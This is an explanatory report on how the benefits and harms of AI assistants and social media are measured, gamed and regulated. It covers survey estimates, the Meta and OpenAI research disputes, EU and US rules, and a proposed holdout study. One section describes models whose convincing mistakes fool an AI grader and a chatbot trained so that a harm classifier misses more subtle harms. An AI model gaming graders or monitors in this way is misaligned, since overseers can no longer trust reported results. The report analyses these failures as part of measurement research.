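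Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this question to 1,908 American users of AI in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, and randomly chose the offer from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated the share of users who would refuse any given amount. Half of users would accept about $11. Adding up the share who would refuse at every dollar from 0 to 500 gives the average valuation, $124.50. The yearly total is then

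$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate was $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The latest, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The estimate has risen since March because the number of users grew, even though the average valuation fell slightly.

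The total depends heavily on the roughly 12% of people who refused even $500. The calculation treats them as if $500 would have been enough, and they account for about $60 of the $124.50. If they would have needed $1,000 on average, the total would be about $255 billion. But nobody in the survey received money or lost access, so people who refused $500 may have been expressing enthusiasm rather than predicting what they would do.

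The survey also asked about giving up every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 tools on average, and many would probably accept very little money to give up just one. A company with half the market therefore can't claim that withdrawing its chatbot would cost Americans $86 billion a year. The loss could be close to zero, as with the two interchangeable chatbots.

### Paying for something you wish did not exist

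A more fundamental objection comes from research on social media. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and told them that their answers could lead to real payments and deactivation.

| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
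|---|---|---|
| User gives it up alone | $55 | $47 |
| User gives it up while others on campus are asked to do the same | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus gives it up, users' answers | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone taking part on campus gives it up, with non-users' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the app while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to leave together. For 1,000 such users, the standard method would record a benefit of $55,000, whereas their answers about the whole campus imply a loss of $24,000. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. As more people join, those who stay away fear missing out and become worse off, until they join a service they would prefer did not exist. When the researchers asked about a maps app for comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without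 it.

Some evidence suggests a similar trap with AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's education. The average rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group about the Turkish experiment in which students did worse on an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot. These parents were willing to pay as much as the others, but 57% of them preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. The question about that preference had no money at stake, so the answers are weaker evidence than the students' choices about TikTok.

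Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so their method could count a benefit even when people are trapped into using AI to keep up with others. In the example of the 100 job applicants, once everyone has the tool, anyone who gives it up alone becomes less likely to get an interview and would want compensation. Adding up the 100 answers would give a large total benefit, even though the tool has not created any interviews.

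Most of the $172 billion probably isn't of this kind. The most common use in the survey was looking for information, and an explanation of a rash is just as useful if the neighbours also have a chatbot. Traps are more likely where people compete, as they do for jobs and grades. They could also arise if chatbots draw people away from something they shared. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people choosing between a chatbot and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it, and proves that a chatbot trained to maximise revenue can leave users worse off than if they had only the forum. To find out how much of the total is a trap, researchers could also ask survey respondents what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in their city to give up AI for a month.

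### One total or separate accounts

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the market's total surplus fell by only 1%, but workers' surplus fell by 4%. Employers gained slightly, and the most able workers lost many jobs to the least able. The 1% figure is a fair summary only if one person's gain can cancel another's loss.

The argument for a single total is that somebody has to make decisions that help some people and harm others. A government that bans a product to protect some people takes a benefit away from others, and it makes that trade-off whether or not it adds the two up. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued in 1939 that if the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Subtracting harms from benefits is easiest to defend when nobody knows in advance who will gain. If a clinical tool prevents ten deaths and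 causes two among patients who all face the same risks, each patient has a better chance of survival with it.

The case for separate accounts is that the winners rarely compensate the losers. A freelancer who loses work because cover letters no longer reveal ability gets nothing from the one who is hired instead. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses across people treats them as one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. Valuing everything in money can also give more weight to rich people's losses, since they can afford to demand more compensation, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and valuations.

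A positive total can also make an avoidable harm look necessary for the benefit. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million users a benefit worth $10 a month each and causes five deaths a month. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, the net benefit is $100 million − $50 million, or $50 million a month. Suppose a safeguard would prevent four of those deaths but make the chatbot slightly more annoying, which lowers each user's benefit by 50 cents a month. The net benefit would rise to $85 million a month. Even someone who accepts a single total should therefore compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself, as well as with no chatbot.

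Separate accounts also have a practical advantage, because the evidence for benefits and harms is rarely equally good. If the number of deaths in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 20 a month, the net effect could be anywhere from a benefit of $100 million to a loss of $100 million. For real chatbots, surveys provide a rough figure for the benefit to users, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the deaths. A single net figure would therefore depend largely on a guess, and reporting benefits and deaths separately would at least let readers see which figure is the guess.

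## How measures of benefit and harm can be gamed

Anyone who measures the effect of an AI system has to choose what to compare it with, what to count and when to stop counting. A company can make these choices in its product's favour, and a critic can make them against it, without either reporting a false number. Good defences exist, but each has gaps.

### Choices within a single trial

A company that sells a chatbot app for lonely adults could test it by randomly giving it to 100 people and putting another 100 on a waiting list. The waiting list is a weak comparison, since many lonely people would otherwise use a free chatbot. Kuta and colleagues' therapy chatbot, for instance, looked effective compared with no intervention but not compared with ChatGPT. A buyer can insist on a comparison with whatever people would use instead, but a comparison that was fair in early 2025 may be weak by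 the time the company quotes it.

Three months later, 45 people in each group were no longer lonely, so the trial found no benefit. However, half of the people with the app stopped using it in the first week.

| | People | No longer lonely | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, kept using it | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| App, gave up | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Waiting list | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The company can announce a success rate of 60% against 45% by leaving out the people who gave up. The intention-to-treat effect prevents this because it counts all 100 people. But researchers still have to find the people who gave up, and a company that doesn't want to hear from them can send one email and record them as unreachable.

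The company could also report a flattering process measure, such as how many people completed the app's breathing exercises. Such measures can improve without a measurable change in outcomes. At Penda, notes improved in both studies, but treatment failure did not measurably fall. Companies can similarly report how many safety features they have launched instead of how many people use them. In August 2026, states suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed a jury internal documents about Instagram's safety tools. According to MLex (2026), the states said the documents showed that Meta knew only a small share of teenagers had adopted the tools. A count of tools launched would have looked like steady progress. Regulators could accept only outcome measures, but most products would then have no evidence at all for years.

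Choosing when to stop a trial can make a useless app appear to have an effect. If the company checks its results at 20 evenly spaced times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, it will find such a difference about 25% of the time even when the app does nothing, and half of those differences will favour the app. Safety committees solve this problem by using stricter thresholds for early checks, but people can still quote the result from whichever date suits them. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on opinion faded within months, so a firm selling political chatbots would quote the early figure, and a developer accused of swaying voters would quote the later one.

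Companies can also make a harm look smaller by redefining an incident. Suppose one in every 2,000 posts on a platform is bullying, and a teenager sees 300 posts a day. The company can truthfully report that bullying makes up 0.05% of views. If such posts turn up at random, the share of teenagers who see at least one in a week is

1 − 0.9995^2100 ≈ 65%

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's internal studies found young users were exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety*, 2026). A difference in units may explain some of that gap.

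A high threshold for removing accounts can also make a harm look rarer than it is. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta removed accounts for attempted sex trafficking only after catching them 17 times (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). Meta replied that it now removes such accounts as soon as someone flags them. Under a 17-strike rule, the number of removed accounts would greatly understate the number of traffickers. When a company changes a definition, it can publish counts under both the old and new definitions for a while. This exposes the change but doesn't help if the old definition was already too narrow.

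### Selecting outcomes and studies

Suppose the loneliness app has no effect, and the company tests 20 independent outcomes, from sleep to self-esteem, at the 5% significance level. As with the many secondary outcomes in the Kenyan trial, chance alone is likely to produce at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%). About half of these false results would make the app look harmful, and the company would not advertise those. The chance of at least one result in the app's favour would still be about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). Real outcomes tend to be correlated, since people who sleep better often feel better too, and this usually lowers both figures.

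Researchers can compensate by testing each outcome at a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. But the trial then needs about 1.9 times as many people to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on a given outcome.

Researchers can preregister a study by filing a dated plan in a public registry. The plan names the main outcome, the comparison, the number of participants and the analysis, so anyone can later check the paper against it. This works only if somebody checks and the plan is specific. If the plan says only that the study will measure "wellbeing", the researchers can still measure 20 outcomes and report whichever looks best. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. Hong and colleagues added an analysis to their laboratory trial after very few novices had finished the tasks, and readers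 who know this can give the added analysis less weight.

A registry also reveals studies that were started but never published. Suppose an AI tutor really raises exam marks by 2 points, and its developer runs many trials, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only estimates above 3.9 points show a statistically significant benefit. About one trial in six will exceed that threshold by chance, and their estimates will average 5 points. If the developer publishes only those trials, readers will think the tutor is two and a half times as effective as it is, even though every published trial was run honestly. However, a registry cannot force anyone to publish, and technology companies rarely register the experiments they run on their own users.

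### The Facebook election study

Preregistration did not protect a well-known social media experiment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, researchers working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed and compared them with users of the normal algorithmic feed. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues. In 2023 they reported in *Science* that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation.

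While the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud after the presidential election. The paper did not mention them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another set of data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

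By a rough calculation, the normal algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but by a smaller margin. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. If the changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm's share would have been only about 22% below the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). If they lowered it only from election day, 3 November, the gap would have been about 32%. Neither figure is a proper correction, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the election itself may have changed what people posted.

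Meta made the changes, and the paper did not mention them. Their effect on the result is uncertain, because the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Nobody has shown that Meta made them to influence the study, and the election is enough to explain them. *Science*'s editor said that no correction was warranted, and Meta said that it had been transparent with the researchers (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). Bagchi and colleagues worry more broadly that a platform that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better.

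Outsiders could guard against this by running a holdout group, a small random share of users who keep a fixed version of the product while everyone else gets the updates. The outsiders would choose the users, keep the list and receive the results directly. If some Facebook users had kept the algorithm of September 2020, researchers could have separated the effect of the emergency changes from the effect of the chronological feed. Those users would also have seen more false claims about the election, which is a serious objection to keeping them on the old algorithm. The company's engineers would still have to run the old version, so the outsiders would need a log of every change to confirm that it stayed fixed.

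### Research that companies stopped

In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. Internal documents quoted in a court filing state that people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". (Horwitz's first account of the filing also named Instagram, but a later version in Carrier Management (2025) names only Facebook.) The school districts' lawyers allege that Meta then shut the research down, although staff had privately assured management that the findings were valid. They also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

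Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for stopping the study. He said it was a pilot meant to overcome expectation effects and had failed, finding only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it (LegalReader). His objection is reasonable, because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do.

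If a company stops pilot studies that find harm because they are flawed, but continues pilots with similar flaws that find benefit, its remaining research will be biased, even if it can defend each decision to stop. It could avoid suspicion by writing down beforehand what a pilot has to achieve for the research to continue.

Both sides accept that the study took place and that Meta ended it, but the courts have not resolved why Meta ended it. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Newsday, 2026), but the concealment finding concerns a different kind of harm from the one Mercury studied. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the states' claims, subject to court approval (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with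 states in landmark trial over teen*). It admitted no wrongdoing.

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Four people told WIRED anonymously that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One who left was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, according to Gizmodo. The sources said his farewell message described a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research (eWeek's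 *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025).

A 2026 New York Times report, summarised in Saunders's *AI Politics 13*, cited anonymous sources who said that Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects, including AI's environmental impact and how ChatGPT influences career decisions. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

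Cunningham's departure and Kwon's memo are well supported, but the claim that OpenAI dropped studies because they might look bad remains an allegation. Nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found. OpenAI has also published unwelcome results, such as the correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness in its trial with MIT. One such paper doesn't refute the allegation, because a company can publish some bad results and withhold others.

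Outside researchers can reduce the problem, depending on the terms of their access. In June 2026, OpenAI offered economists grants and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The economists design and analyze their studies independently, but must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication through a company review. The review sensibly covers privacy and accuracy, but it also covers "appropriate context", which could mean almost anything. The call for proposals has no rule for resolving disagreements between OpenAI and a researcher. Anthropic had a comparable power when it redacted METR's assessment.

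### A result that nobody could check

In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool used at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool had supposedly produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder. Economists discussed the paper widely. It seemed to provide evidence that studies of AI usually lack, because it traced the tool's effect from the laboratory to finished products.

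The following May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings. They had reported their concerns to MIT, which then reviewed the paper in confidence. Citing student privacy law, MIT did not disclose the outcome of the review, so the public does not know what was wrong with the data or how the problem arose. The disavowal removes one reason to think that AI helps materials scientists, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

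Preregistration would not have been enough here, because a study can follow its registered plan and still use unreliable data. Outsiders would have needed the raw records and a way to confirm them with the company. Releasing data does expose problems. Bagchi and colleagues could question the Facebook study only because Meta had shared a second dataset with academics. By the time they wrote, however, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

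Releasing all the data is harder for chatbots because conversations can reveal who wrote them. Researchers could instead work in a secure facility and take out only totals, or an auditor could see everything on the public's behalf. Meta's settlement with the states gives an independent auditor access to raw data, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Parents would have to trust the auditor and the states without seeing the figures.

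### Measures that an AI system can influence

When Anthropic adjusted its productivity estimates to account for failed tasks, it used Claude to judge whether Claude had succeeded. A model that grades its own work may miss an error when it writes an answer and miss it again when it grades that answer. A constant error rate would be manageable, but the rate can change from one model to the next. In an invented example, two models each succeed at 60% of tasks, and the grader correctly passes 95% of those successes.

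| | Failures the grader wrongly passes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69% |
| New model | 50% | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% |

A new model can get higher ratings than the old one without being any better at the work, if its wrong answers are more convincing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to get high ratings rewards convincing mistakes as much as correct answers.

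The developer could have people grade a random sample, or use a rival's model as the grader. A person with ten minutes may still miss the same mistake, and a rival's model may have been trained on much of the same text. Later events, such as whether a piece of code is still in use after a month, are a better test, but usage logs often end too early to record them.

When a company trains a product to reduce the harms it monitors, other harms can increase. Suppose that, per million conversations, a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies that a classifier catches and 300 subtler ones that it misses, such as hints that a user's friends don't really care. The company trains the chatbot until the classifier catches only 35. If the subtler replies rise to 400, the company can report a 65% fall in harmful replies even though the total has risen from 400 to 435. OpenAI reported a 65% fall in responses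 that broke its guidelines on self-harm. Nothing suggests that subtler harms grew in that case, but we can't rule it out from the percentage alone.

The school districts allege that Meta knew that optimising its products for teenagers' engagement also served them more harmful content, and went ahead anyway. Meta disputes their account.

An outside body could keep some of its measures secret so that a company cannot train its product to satisfy them. But the public can't scrutinise secret measures, and the company will gradually work out from its results what is being measured. Secret measures also cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Open-ended reports from users, of the kind Dai and colleagues propose, can reveal some of the harms that nobody anticipated.

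### Layoffs and savings credited to AI

Companies also make claims about AI to investors, who would rather hear that a firm is cutting jobs because of new technology than because customers are leaving. Suppose a firm with falling sales cuts 1,000 jobs that cost $100,000 a year each. It would have cut 800 of them without AI, and the AI costs $5 million a year. The firm can announce that it is saving $100 million a year as it moves to AI, although AI accounts for only 200 of the cuts, which save $20 million, or $15 million after subtracting the cost of the AI.

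The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. That figure measured the volume of work but not its quality. In 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

Employers' statements can understate AI's part in layoffs as well as exaggerate it, because an employer that fears angry staff or new regulation may prefer to blame the economy. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers to say in their mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed, but the answer is still the employer's own opinion about what would have happened without it.

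Comparisons between firms are more trustworthy than layoff notices or announcements to investors, neither of which would reveal that a firm is using AI to avoid hiring. Chen and Stratton found no detectable change in total employment after firms adopted coding agents. Researchers can also check whether a firm later hires contractors to do the work that AI supposedly took over.

### Critics and claimants select cases too

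People who want to show harm can also choose which results to report. Suppose a campaign group holds 500 test conversations with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of them. The group's chance of getting at least one transcript with dangerous advice is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. The transcript would be genuine, but readers could not tell from it whether the chatbot fails once in 500 conversations or every time. The group should therefore publish its script and the number of attempts. A 0.2% failure rate can still matter, because it would mean dangerous advice in 200,000 out of 100 million conversations.

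Critics can also pick a comparison that suits them, for example by measuring a chatbot against an excellent therapist when most of its users would have had no therapist. Former employees who speak to journalists are a selected group, because satisfied colleagues have less reason to come forward.

Lawyers choose which documents to quote, and a few sentences from years of internal messages could mislead. Stone complained that the school districts relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions", but the complaint is weaker because Meta opposed unsealing the documents that would have let readers judge for themselves.

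Holding both sides to the same standard of evidence would be unfair, because a company can preregister an experiment on millions of its users and publish all the results, while a whistleblower has only the documents they came across at work. A court trial partly makes up for this, because each side can respond to the other's selection of evidence with its own documents and witnesses. In the states' case against Meta, the trial was due to last until early October, but the settlement ended it in its second week.

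## What laboratories and regulators could require

Most defences against gaming work only if somebody can make companies adopt them, because companies rarely volunteer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scores each for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand how the evaluation worked). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

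Those averages exaggerate the difference. The researchers scored developers' reports whether or not they discussed these subjects, but found outside studies by searching for the subjects, so the sample would rarely have included an outside study that didn't discuss them. Changes in developers' own reporting over time are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study, and developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

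A developer could score 3 on every subject without studying any users. The seven subjects mostly concern the model and how the developer made it, and the researchers deliberately left out effects on people and society.

Monitoring after release has a similar gap. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort this monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works, stays online, serves its users well, resists attack, obeys the law and "promotes human flourishing". Practitioners were still asking how to define impact for the last kind.

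They also asked whether anyone had set baselines. A baseline here is usually the system's own earlier performance. If an assistant's accuracy falls from 92% to 88%, the company has reason to investigate. But the drop doesn't show whether users were better off with the assistant than without it, because they might have done better or worse with a search engine in both periods.

### What the law requires now

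None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires the maker of a general chatbot to estimate what would have happened to users without the chatbot.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Causal link demanded | Comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Selling a high-risk system | None | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Established or reasonably likely | No |
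| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a very powerful general-purpose model | Established or reasonably suspected | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | An approved researcher's request to a very large platform | None, but the research must concern systemic risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | For most kinds, that the event led to injury or death | No |
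| US rules for medical devices | An application to sell the device; later, a death, serious injury or malfunction | The device may have caused or contributed to it | Sometimes, before sale |

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect performance data throughout each system's life, so that they can check that it still complies with the Act (European Commission's *Article 72*). A provider of hiring software could do this for years without asking whether employers made better or fairer choices than they would have without it.

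Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers have 15 days to report most of them, 10 days for a death and 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission's *Article 73*). They must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the cause. This protects evidence, since investigators may want to rerun the same input on the unaltered system.

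The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts the but-for test that courts use and requires only that the AI system probably caused the harm. Indirect harm counts, as when a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses an illness. Harm from foreseeable misuse can also count, but harm from a user's unexpected mistakes does not.

The but-for test works for a visible error in one patient's scan, but it can miss a small increase in a common harm. Suppose a hospital's triage software raises deaths from 20 to 22 per 1,000 patients, and nothing distinguishes the two extra deaths from the others. The probability that the software caused any given death is then 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If "reasonably likely" means more likely than not, the provider does not have to report any of the 22. Only a comparison with similar patients elsewhere would reveal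 the increase.

Articles 72 and 73 also probably do not bind many companies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, did not postpone them, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026. But the regulation did postpone the Act's central rules for high-risk systems, including the one that defines which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due by September 2027, could still recommend a comparison group.

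The AI Act classes the most powerful general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the deadlines run from 2 to 15 days, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Providers could have to report a death linked to a chatbot if they suspect that the model was a cause.

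The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over assistants that a company builds on its own model. The Office can order the company to preserve data and give access to the system, and it can appoint outside experts. However, it can use what it learns only to enforce the Act, and its new list of powers doesn't include experiments.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can make very large platforms and search engines share data with approved independent researchers who study systemic risks, including risks to mental health. These services must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and be designated as very large by the Commission. The Digital Omnibus recognises that an AI system may itself qualify as a very large platform. Under the detailed rules, researchers may request the results of A/B tests, which are a company's own randomised comparisons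 of product versions. Article 40 could therefore give researchers access to unpublished experiments, but it can't make a company run new ones.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of the binding rules come from state laws, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single event. The law does not cover loneliness or loss of skill, even if they affect millions of users.

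The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the only regulator in the table that sometimes asks for a comparison group. It clears most AI medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Developers often show this by testing the software on past scans, which compares products rather than patients. For the riskiest devices, the FDA requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from a controlled trial. After release, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, a much weaker standard than the but-for test. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices. None of these rules apply to a chatbot if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

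### A plan for one assistant

Before a major release, a regulator could require a plan for measuring the assistant's effects. Suppose a company has 20 million adult users and wants to give its assistant a memory of past conversations. The plan's main outcome measure is the share of users who need emergency care for a mental health crisis each year, which is 0.5% with the current version.

A company could invite 2 million randomly chosen users to join a study that links their accounts to health and employment records. If 400,000 agreed, it would randomly assign 40,000 of them to a holdout group that keeps the old version of its AI system for a year, and give the other 360,000 the new one. The company would need to get consent before assigning the groups, because if it asked after the release, people who liked the new version might agree more readily, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

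The smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.005 × 0.995 × (1/40,000 + 1/360,000)) ≈ 0.1 percentage points

where 2.8 is the square root of the 7.85 in the formula for the Kenyan trial. The study could therefore detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%. Across 20 million users, that would mean 20,000 extra emergencies a year, and hardly any hospital would trace its share of them to a software update.

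A holdout of individuals misses effects on people who don't use the assistant, such as job applicants who lose interviews to those who do. The company therefore releases the new version to everyone else in stages, with ten of 40 regions joining each month in random order. During the second month, 20 regions have it and 20 do not. If regional rates of emergency care typically differ by 10% for other reasons, this comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 9%:

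2.8 × 10% × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 9%

If one resident in five uses the assistant, a 20% rise among users would raise a region's rate by only 4%. The staggered release would miss the harm that the holdout can detect, but it could reveal a large spillover.

Linked records show what happened to people after they closed the app, including people who have stopped using the assistant. Surveys are a poor substitute because, as one participant told Rao and colleagues, people tend to ignore pop-up questions unless they are unhappy.

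An outside analyst preregisters the outcomes, receives the records directly and publishes the results 18 months after the first region gets the new version. That allows three months for the last regions to get it, twelve months of follow-up and three months to obtain and analyse the records.

| Part of the plan | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Overlooking gains that come at other people's expense | The last regions wait three months |
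| Holdout | Having no counterfactual once everyone has the product | Running and securing the old version for a year |
| Preregistered outcomes | Reporting only the flattering results | A few weeks of work before release |
| Linked records | Counting minutes of use or satisfaction instead of health and earnings | Fees, and results that cover only people who consent |
| Outside analyst | The company redefining or burying a harm | Salaries, perhaps $1 million for four people for a year |
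| Fixed publication date | Indefinite delay | Bad news may come out at a bad time |

If the new version is worth $2 a month more to each user than the old one, the holdout group also loses $960,000 of benefit over the year. These are rough figures for an invented company, but they suggest such a plan would be cheap for a product with 20 million users. Time and legal risk may be bigger obstacles. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve even studies exempt from full ethics review.

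A company that measures harm also produces evidence for people who sue it. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report in good faith. A broad safe harbour would be unfair to injured users, who may have no other evidence. A narrower rule could prevent courts from treating the decision to run a study as an admission of guilt, while still letting claimants use the results.

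The plan's main weakness is that it only compares one version with another. If both versions make users equally lonely, the holdout will show no difference. To measure that shared effect, the analyst could pay a random group of consenting adults to stop using all AI assistants for a month, though a month is too short to show harms that develop slowly.

### Privacy, fairness and secrecy

Linking chatbot accounts to hospital records would seriously invade privacy if analysts read the conversations, but the main analysis doesn't need them. The company can send the health authority a list of consenting participants, each marked A or B, and the authority can return four numbers, for example 200 emergencies among 40,000 people in group A and 2,160 among 360,000 in group B. No medical histories or conversations are exchanged. These numbers can show whether harm rose, but not why.

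Consent would matter legally as well as morally. The Digital Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data without consent only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and forbids them to share those data with anyone else. That exception would not cover an outside analyst's study of changes in health.

A holdout withholds a useful product from some users, but companies often release features gradually anyway. Choosing at random who waits lets a company measure the product's effect by comparing users who have it with those who don't. An independent committee can end the holdout early if one group does much worse. Urgent security and safety fixes should go to both groups, with a dated record of each change. A holdout is much harder to justify for something already known to work. A company shouldn't withhold a proven suicide safeguard to estimate its effect more precisely.

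Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies tend to claim. A rival told that an update raised emergencies by 0.1 percentage points would learn almost nothing about how to build the model. Details of training methods could be more useful to a rival, and Anthropic had a plausible reason to remove some of them from METR's assessment. A regulator could let companies redact how a system works but not what happened to its users, and let the analyst state publicly whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Under Article 40, a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a data request that would expose trade secrets, and the regulator then decides whether to make them.

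### Models that change every month

A year-long study of one version of an AI assistant may describe a product that no longer exists. For medical devices, the FDA can partly solve this problem by approving a plan for future changes in advance, which lets the manufacturer update the software within agreed limits without a new application. A registered measurement plan could similarly describe how the company will update its assistant and include a comparison between users who get every update and users who keep the version from the start of the year.

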